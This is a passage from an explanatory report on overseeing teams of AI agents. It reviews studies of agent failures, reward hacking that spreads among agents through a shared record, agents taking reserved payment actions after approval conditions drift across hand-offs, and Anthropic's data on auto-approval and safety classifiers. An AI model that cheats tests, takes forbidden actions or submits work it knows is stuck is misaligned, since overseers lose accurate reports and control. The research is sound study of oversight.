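An orchestrator therefore helps most when the team already has the right information and only needs to combine it. In the refund team, the orchestrator might notice that a worker overlooked a delivery date, but it would help less with a misreading that all the workers shared.

Kim and colleagues also tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Those with a central orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. This suggests that mixing models could reduce accuracy somewhat, though the test did not measure whether it helps catch shared misreadings. In all three model families, using the stronger model among the workers helped more than using it as the orchestrator. A company might therefore save money by choosing a weaker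 model as the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator decides what reaches the supervisor.

### Faults of design, coordination and checking

Scores show how often teams fail, but someone has to read the records to find out why. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts examined runs from seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. The systems failed in 41% to 87% of their runs. From the records, the researchers identified 14 types of fault. Annotators applied these categories consistently, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI labeller matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, and the collection grew to more than 1,600 runs.

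Cemri and colleagues group the faults into three categories. Design faults (44.2% of the total) come from how the system defines tasks and roles or decides when to stop. Coordination faults (32.3%) arise between agents during the work. Checking faults (23.5%) occur when the team stops too early or fails to verify its work properly.

They do not sort the faults by how visible they would be to a supervisor. The last column below is a rough attempt to do so, based on the least that a person would have to look at:

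| Category | Fault | Share | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% | Progress display |
| Design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Progress display |
| Design | Disobeying the task instructions | 11.8% | Comparing the work with the instructions |
| Design | Losing earlier conversation | 2.8% | Close reading of the record |
| Design | Acting outside its role | 1.5% | Comparing the work with the instructions |
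| Coordination | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Close reading of the record |
| Coordination | Drifting off the task | 7.4% | Comparing the work with the instructions |
| Coordination | Not asking about something unclear | 6.8% | Close reading of the record |
| Coordination | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Progress display |
| Coordination | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Close reading of the record |
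| Coordination | Withholding information | 0.8% | Close reading of the record |
| Checking | Approving faulty work | 9.1% | Close reading of the record |
| Checking | Skipping or cutting short a check | 8.2% | Comparing the work with the instructions |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Comparing the work with the instructions |

By this estimate, a supervisor who watched only a progress display could notice about 30% of the faults. Another 35% would require comparing the work with what the person had asked for. The last 35% would require close reading, and sometimes repeating the check or knowing something the agents did not. Design faults are the easiest to see, mainly because a team that repeats itself or never finishes makes no visible progress. They are also the easiest for developers to fix in advance, so the faults left for supervisors will probably be harder to see, on average,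 than those in this table.

Close reading also has limits. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators with software backgrounds marked the earliest point in a failed run where someone could have acted on the fault. All three chose exactly the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. They agreed less about the main type of fault, with a kappa of 0.62. The annotators knew that the run had failed and had practised on similar records, advantages that a supervisor reading an apparently successful run does not have.

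*MASIF* (2026) studies mistakes that do not decide the outcome, in both successful and failed runs. For example, a refund worker might misread a delivery date but still make the right decision because the customer was well within the time limit. The outcome would not reveal the mistake, but the same mistake could lead to a wrong refusal the next day.

The share of failures from each cause also depends heavily on the system. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) examined failed runs from three systems. Poor division of the task caused 34% of failures in the first system and none in the other two. In the second, 95% of failures came from missing a critical record or querying measurements wrongly, which never happened in the others. A company would have to classify its own agent team's failures before deciding what the team's supervisor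 should watch.

The list by Cemri and colleagues also misses many failures that appear once companies build and maintain such systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in that list. In a closer look at 50 of these reports, the figure was 78%. However, the older list distinguishes more finely between coordination faults.

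### How a fault passes from one agent to the next

Many coordination faults begin when one agent hands work to another. Qi and colleagues' AgentAsk classification sorts these faults into missing data, corrupted information, references that change meaning, and gaps in the receiving agent's abilities. The kettle case involves a reference that changes meaning. If one agent writes "date: 33 days ago" to mean the order date, the next may read it as the delivery date, even though both handle the number correctly.

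*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how different arrangements of agents let errors through in forecasting tasks. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's forecasts until the one with the correct minority view gave it up. A supervisor who saw only the final answer would see confidence in the first case and consensus in the second, which normally look like good signs.

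Checking the finished work against the original goal can catch some of this. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues got a 15.6% improvement by adding a check against the high-level objective. The size of the gain suggests that better checking helps but does not make up for other weaknesses in the team.

### How cheating spreads

The faults described so far are mistakes, but agents can also break a rule they have read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether their teammates then do the same. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how a system grades the work. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked.

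The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer.

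In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of submissions. The system marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later experiments changed one feature at a time. These results all come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

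| What agents saw before submitting | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| An empty record and a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label and a warning from an honest agent | 21% |
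| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined and almost always rejected | 34% |

The second row shows that agents can start cheating without seeing another agent do it. One sentence explaining how the system accepted work was enough to make many agents put passing the test above the rule. Agents then seem to copy cheats for two reasons. An accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed, which explains why the label makes such a difference. A cheat also shows other agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats the system had rejected.

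Results varied greatly by model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other models from the same company may behave differently, since Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline rates mainly describe that model.

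Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and the system didn't label any work as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone can't prove that neighbours caused the difference, because Vaid didn't control which agents had cheating neighbours, apart from placing the planted agent. The smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw, make it much more likely that neighbours were the cause.

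Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem in 70% of cases if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to that of the comparison group. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem.

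### Why testing agents one at a time can mislead

Suppose a company tests agents one at a time on a task with a flawed check and finds that 7% cheat. It then has eight of them work on the task as a team. If each has a 7% chance of cheating at first, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93⁸, or 44%. If the system accepts that cheat and shows it to the team, and 94% of the others then cheat too, about 42% of agents will cheat on average across many such teams.

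Teams would differ widely from that average. In more than half of them nobody would cheat, and in the rest nearly everyone would, so a company that tried two or three teams might well see no problem. Larger teams are also more likely to include an agent that cheats first, and with sixteen agents the chance rises to 69%.

The single-agent test would have measured each agent correctly, but it misleads because it leaves out the shared record, which changes what the agents do even when their instructions and underlying model stay the same. Tests of a team should therefore include realistic records of earlier work, including some work that was wrong but accepted. Vaid tested only programming tasks with one faulty check and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it remains unknown how often cheating starts in companies' own teams.

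The results also affect how a supervisor should correct a fault. In the refund team, a supervisor might reverse a wrong refusal but leave the worker's note in the shared file. Vaid's audit notes suggest that many agents could keep copying a decision after someone has reversed it. Deleting the note might work better, although Vaid did not test this. Restarting the workers might also help, because little of the habit passed to fresh agents.

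When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. But most agents ignored the warning once the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and should circulate warnings before accepting it. A supervisor who reads a weekly summary would normally step in after the system had accepted the cheat, when a warning has the least effect.

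### Agents as judges of other agents

The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 cheats. It ran on the same model as the workers, yet 34% of the workers cheated after seeing the code it had examined. An agent working to finish a task can evidently commit a violation that it would recognise if its job were to look for one. This supports having separate agents do the work and check it, provided that rejected work does not stay where others can copy it.

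Recognising a forbidden shortcut is easier than judging quality, because the rule defines what to look for. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the kind of work its staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects. It judges the results by the standards it sets for people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) describes a later round with six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

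That preference is a problem for any team whose agents review work without a person. An orchestrator could confirm its workers' errors and also undo a person's correction. For example, a human supervisor might rewrite a refusal so that it explains the delivery date more clearly, and an orchestrator asked to choose the better version might restore the original. Epoch's tests cover a small number of tasks at one organisation, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

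An agent is more useful as a judge when people give it a specific standard and cases with known answers. The refund supervisor could write down that the 30 days run from delivery, add a few decided cases such as the kettle, and have a separate agent check every refusal against them. The supervisor could then plant wrong refusals to measure how many the judge catches. The judge would have to work mostly from actions and results because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

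## Tests of whether agents ask when instructions are unclear

A judge agent can apply a rule the supervisor has written down, but someone must first notice when a rule is missing or unclear. In AI-first orchestration, this is mainly the agents' job. Researchers have tested how well agents do it by giving them incomplete instructions and a simulated person to ask.

### Four kinds of unclear instruction

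An instruction to the refund team could be unclear in four ways:

- A fact is missing. The supervisor tells workers to refund postage up to the usual limit, but nobody has told them the limit.
- The goal is vague. "Be generous to loyal customers" leaves open who counts as loyal and how generous to be. The "30 days" rule is vague in a narrower way, since it has two plausible readings.
- Goals conflict. One rule promises a refund for faulty headphones, and another forbids refunds for any headphones that the customer has opened.
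- The goal changes during the work. On Monday the supervisor tells the team to refuse returns after 30 days. On Wednesday, after a postal strike, the supervisor allows 45 days, but some workers still follow Monday's instruction.

A missing fact is the easiest problem to fix, because the supervisor can supply it in one reply. A vague goal or a conflict may require a decision that the shop has never made. When a goal changes, the agents don't need to ask anything as long as they drop the old instruction.

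In *LHAW*, a test built from long tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced a specific detail. Agents may notice a missing detail more easily when it is deleted altogether, because phrases such as "the file" or "within 30 days" look complete.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Agents can guess when they should have asked, or ask when they could have worked out the answer. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of questions: they interrupt people, delay the work and, if there are too many, erode trust. As with human review, a question is worth asking if the expected loss it prevents, pL, exceeds the harm from asking, c, where p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong and L is the loss if it is. This rule assumes that the reply is correct.

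If a question costs the shop £2 in time and delay, and a wrong refusal costs it £40, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If the two readings of "30 days" are equally likely, guessing costs £20 on average, so the agent should ask.

One answer can also settle many cases. If the misreading causes five wrong refusals a day, it costs £200 a day, and a single £2 question would prevent it. But asking about all 187 of the team's daily requests would cost £374 a day, more than the misreading, and would risk approval fatigue.

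The agent has to estimate p, and its estimate can be wrong. A worker that estimates a 1% chance of being wrong about the order date would expect to lose £0.40 by guessing, so it would not ask, even if the true chance were 50%. Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. An agent can be sure of its prediction even when the instruction is ambiguous.

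Agents can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests research agents, treats this as separate from asking a question or showing no sign of noticing the problem. A worker that writes "counted from the order date" on each refusal doesn't interrupt the supervisor, and an auditor can find the misreading quickly.

### How often agents ask, and what they gain

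Many of these tests start from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which took 500 real software problems and used a language model to shorten each description, removing details such as error messages. Six models tried to fix the problems with the full description, with the short one, and with the short one plus a simulated user who had the full text.

The agents almost never asked questions unless instructed to. When the researchers required them to ask, performance improved by up to 74% over working from the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it achieved with full information, while Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

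In a second experiment, agents received either the complete or the incomplete version of each problem and could choose whether to ask questions. When neutrally invited to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete problems. When told that questions were critical to success, it asked none on 18%, and it asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the complete problems. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the complete problems. Qwen 3 Coder is about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at fixing fully described problems but never asked under any wording, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will recognise when it needs help.

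Pu and colleagues extended this approach to longer work, removing one or two pieces of information from office, coding and tool-use tasks to create 285 incomplete versions. Trial runs showed which gaps always caused failure and which ones agents could fill for themselves. These are some of their results, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Tasks | Model | Runs with a question | Solved with no user to ask | Solved with a user to ask |
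|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Coding | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Coding | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 asked most often and gained the most overall, but it gained less per question than most other models. Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost as much on the tool-use tasks while interrupting the user less.

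One sentence about the user had a large effect on how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the instructions described a user waiting to answer, but only 124 when they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gain in partial progress also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

### Gaps that appear during the work

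Agents often can't know what to ask until they have started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks, most with three to five gaps that an agent would discover as it worked. In one task, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of quick. About 42% of the gaps were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions.

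| Model | Database tasks solved: full information / had to ask | Gaps asked about | Software tasks solved: full information / had to ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 5% | 14% | 67% / 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 17% | 23% | 67% / 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 35% | 59% | 85% / 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 39% | 61% | 69% / 9% | 35% |

The low success rates partly reflect the test's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve by guessing, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that finds 60% of gaps would find all four in a task only 13% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 34% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is a better guide to ordinary work, but it was below two thirds for every model.

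The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they were missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A supervisor could use a program to search the record for such remarks, but this would miss the first kind of failure.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the data, but only 11% when it could just read the task. This is a problem for designs such as OrchVis, in which the user agrees on goals before work begins. An orchestrator might see nothing wrong with "30 days" until a worker reached a case like the kettle.

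### Unclear limits and finished work

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different gaps in instructions. Each of 48 tasks had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints (which include permitted actions and approval rules) were either vague or missing. The study tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory, over 20,160 runs.

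| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
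| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An unclear goal usually stopped the agents from finishing, which a supervisor would notice. With unclear constraints, they finished about as often as usual but broke the rules. The 0% in the last row is partly a product of the test, which held agents to limits nobody had told them. The vague version is fairer, and in that version about 39% of all runs finished the task but broke a constraint.

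Questions would have helped least with constraints, because agents rarely asked about them. The last column is an estimate, since nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the average result for the complete task, which assumes that the reply would have supplied all the missing information.

Agents also asked more often in one harness (26.6% of incomplete runs) than in the other three (8.5–10.7%). A company could therefore change how often its agents consult people by updating their software, even if it keeps the same model.

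### Giving one agent the job of noticing

If agents miss gaps in their instructions because they are focused on finishing a task, a separate agent could look for those gaps. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?* by having one agent look for missing information in incomplete software problems while another wrote the code. The pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and asked more questions about complex problems than simple ones.

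The gain is useful, but this arrangement still depends on a model noticing unclear instructions. *CONTRA* (2026) found that the method often missed necessary questions. CONTRA's own approach generates a wide range of possible questions, then tests which ones could change how the program behaves. With all four coding agents tested, it identified necessary questions better than Edwards and Schuster's method. In the refund team, a checking agent could calculate each refusal from both dates and ask the supervisor if the results differed. This check would catch the kettle case immediately, but only if something had already suggested trying the delivery date.

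Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. Newer models may therefore do much better than those in these tests, particularly if developers reward them for asking questions as well as for finishing tasks.

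### What a simulated user leaves out

These experiments probably overstate how much asking helps, because a simulated user replies at once, has the missing information and doesn't tire of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real person. A refund supervisor might answer the next morning, misread the question or give two workers different answers. Timing matters in long tasks, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for such tasks do not vary when the answer arrives.

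The tests also need a right answer, which researchers usually create by hiding part of a complete instruction. Pu and colleagues explicitly exclude requests with several valid interpretations. But the shop may never have decided which date starts the 30 days. The agent would then be asking the supervisor to make policy, and there would be no hidden text to check the answer against. People may also change their minds once they see results, as those supervising the aquarium task did.

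In *Why AI Agents Still Need You*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues took a more realistic approach by observing 19 developers as they worked with an agent on 33 open software problems. Such studies show how real people reply, but they have no complete version of each instruction with which to measure what the agent gained by asking.

### Instructions that change

Agents may also need to disregard instructions that the user has since changed. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revised the request. In 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated information in the conversations increased. All eight models produced fewer fully correct solutions when they had to work out the request from a changing conversation than when they received the same final task directly.

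In another test, keeping an explicit list of the current requirements raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. For the refund team, this suggests replacing "30 days" with "45 days" in the shared file instead of adding a note below it. Encouraging workers to ask questions would help less, because Wednesday's instruction is clear to a worker that has lost track of Monday's.

### How a condition disappears between agents

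Even a clear instruction can become unclear on its way through a team. Suppose the refund team has grown and the orchestrator now works through a lead agent for electronics. The supervisor writes: "Clear the electronics returns by Friday. Get my approval before paying any refund over £200." The instruction then passes through three hand-offs:

| Hand-off | What the next agent receives | What has happened to the condition |
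|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to lead agent | "Clear the electronics returns by Friday. Refunds over £200 need the supervisor's approval." | It no longer states that approval must come first |
| Lead agent to worker | "Refund valid electronics returns by Friday. The supervisor will sign off the larger ones." | The limit has gone, and approval sounds like a later formality |
| Worker to payment agent | "Pay £340 for the returned laptop today. The return is valid." | It has disappeared |

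Each message is a plausible summary of the one before. The payment agent has no reason to ask questions, because its instruction is complete. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, in which a condition stops governing what the team does even though each agent may appear to comply.

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent correctly reported that an action lacked approval, and the researchers varied the hand-off to the agent that would act. When the hand-off carried the full condition, no agent took the forbidden action. When it left the approval for someone else to deal with, the condition lost its force in 76.7% of cases and agents took the forbidden action in 60.8%. The researchers designed these hand-offs to weaken the condition, so the rates do not show how often this happens in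 ordinary work.

In one comparison, agents took the forbidden action in 81.2% of cases when the hand-off left out a prerequisite, such as an approval. Restoring only the prerequisite reduced this to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label reduced it to zero. "Do not pay until the supervisor approves" should therefore work better than "needs approval".

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents write their own hand-offs, which gives a better idea of how often conditions are lost when work is passed on. Each of its 600 office tasks reserved some actions for the user. In one, agents had to check and prepare payments to suppliers but not issue any until the user approved. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, distributed teams in 0.7%, and hierarchical teams in 11.7%. Among the hierarchical teams, the rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents and 19.8%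 with three. These teams also completed more of the work, so a company that measured only completion would prefer them.

More than 70% of the losses occurred at the first hand-off, when the lead agent restated the task. Deeper hierarchies did not consistently lose more conditions, but they acted on the losses more often. How often teams did so depended heavily on the worker model. Centralised teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol often lost the condition but took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate was 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for teams of Nano alone.

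Li and Wang found larger losses with a smaller model. In their test, cited by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Signed but Not Safe*, the loss or weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with one agent to 85% with an orchestrator and subagents. Hand-offs can also add conditions. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found restrictions nobody had set in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of another's, and permissions nobody had given in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. An invented restriction might send the refund supervisor needless approval requests, while an invented permission could lead an agent to release money without authorization.

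Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. The first resembles Tomašev and colleagues' proposal that agents pass on only the permissions each part of the work requires. It eliminated unauthorised actions, but agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions they attempted. The second kept the permissions outside the chain and checked every action against the user's original request. It greatly reduced unauthorised actions and lowered completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The system automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the test did not measure how carefully a person would review such requests.

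A check against the original instruction would stop the refund team's £340 payment. It would still let the team refuse the kettle refund, because "within 30 days" can be read as counting from the order date.

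## Usage data and surveys on the autonomy people grant

Unlike tests with simulated users, records of everyday use show how much freedom people give agents when using them for their own work. The most detailed published records come from Anthropic, which can follow entire sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code.

### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could not reliably group the API calls into sessions.

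In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a very small share of use.

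The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It suggests that people were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks while the product improved. From mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

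Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, especially for teams of agents. An agent that divides its work among subagents may finish sooner, so turns can get shorter even as the agents do more on their own.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because staff had stopped paying attention, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

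### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

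On the public interface, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. For example, when an agent is sorting customer messages, Claude can mistake one for a supervisor's instruction.

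Across all tasks, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which a refund team does in almost every case. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and customer service for no more than a few per cent, so these averages are weak evidence about refund teams. Anthropic may also have missed people who reviewed the work later, outside the records it could see.

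Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
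| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was to clarify a vague request. Most requests might have been clear, or Claude might often have failed to notice unclear ones, as agents did in the tests with incomplete instructions. Nobody knows how many of the turns without a question needed one. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

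### Active monitoring or less checking

Experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, experienced users may check less overall and interrupt more for other reasons.

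Experienced users may interrupt more often per turn because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, a possibility Anthropic mentions. Each of their turns may also contain more work. A later study of Claude Code, described below, found that a prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to about 600 words of output, and a prompt from an expert to about 3,200. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt once every 12,000 words and experienced users once every 36,000. The comparison is imperfect, since an expert in accounting may be new to Claude Code, but it shows how interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per unit of work fall.

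Interruptions may also partly replace rejections. Users later rejected about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If a turn contained five requests and each had a 3% chance of rejection, the user would reject at least one in 14% of turns. Someone who switched to auto-approval would lose those chances to reject a request, yet the observed rise in interruptions is only four percentage points. This explanation applies only if Anthropic counted rejections separately from interruptions, as its description suggests.

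The most experienced users are unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way, or whose agents caused trouble, had probably stopped long before then. The data therefore cannot show that an ordinary user who keeps using the agent will come to supervise it the same way.

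The news site The Decoder drew a more modest conclusion from the same figures. Its article *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Even these users let 91% of turns run without interruption, and only about a third of all interruptions supplied context or a correction.

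To choose between the two explanations, Anthropic would have to know whether people interrupted when they should have. Auto-approval and interruption rates do not measure effective oversight, because stopping a correct change counts as an intervention, while carefully reading one and letting it stand does not.

### When people approve almost everything

Six months later, Anthropic took a less favourable view of how people approve actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and concluded that many were clicking through by reflex. A high approval rate alone does not prove this, because most requests are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

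The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single actions, which favours designs where a person agrees on the plan first. But rejecting a plan can also be a normal way to refine it, while a request to run a command usually leaves little to refine. People may also reject routine plans, such as the refund supervisor's, less often.

The 97% figure covers only the permission requests that people still saw. By mid-2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

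Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This evidence suggests that people who approve each step check less as a session goes on. It does not show what experienced users do when they watch an agent without approving each step.

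Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless users had chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe, checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

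The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that it is better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

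This kind of automatic check is aimed more at dangerous actions than at mistaken ones, so the wrong refusal in the kettle case would probably pass it. The supervisor might also be less likely to see the refusal, because auto mode removes the request that would have shown it to them.

The change of default makes later usage data harder to compare with February's, because people used to choose auto-approval and now often have it because they left the settings alone. In the February study, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study's data support these doubts about approval, but do not yet support the assumption that monitoring works better.

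### Who decides what to do and how to do it

Approvals and interruptions show when a person could have changed the work, but not who shaped it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude.

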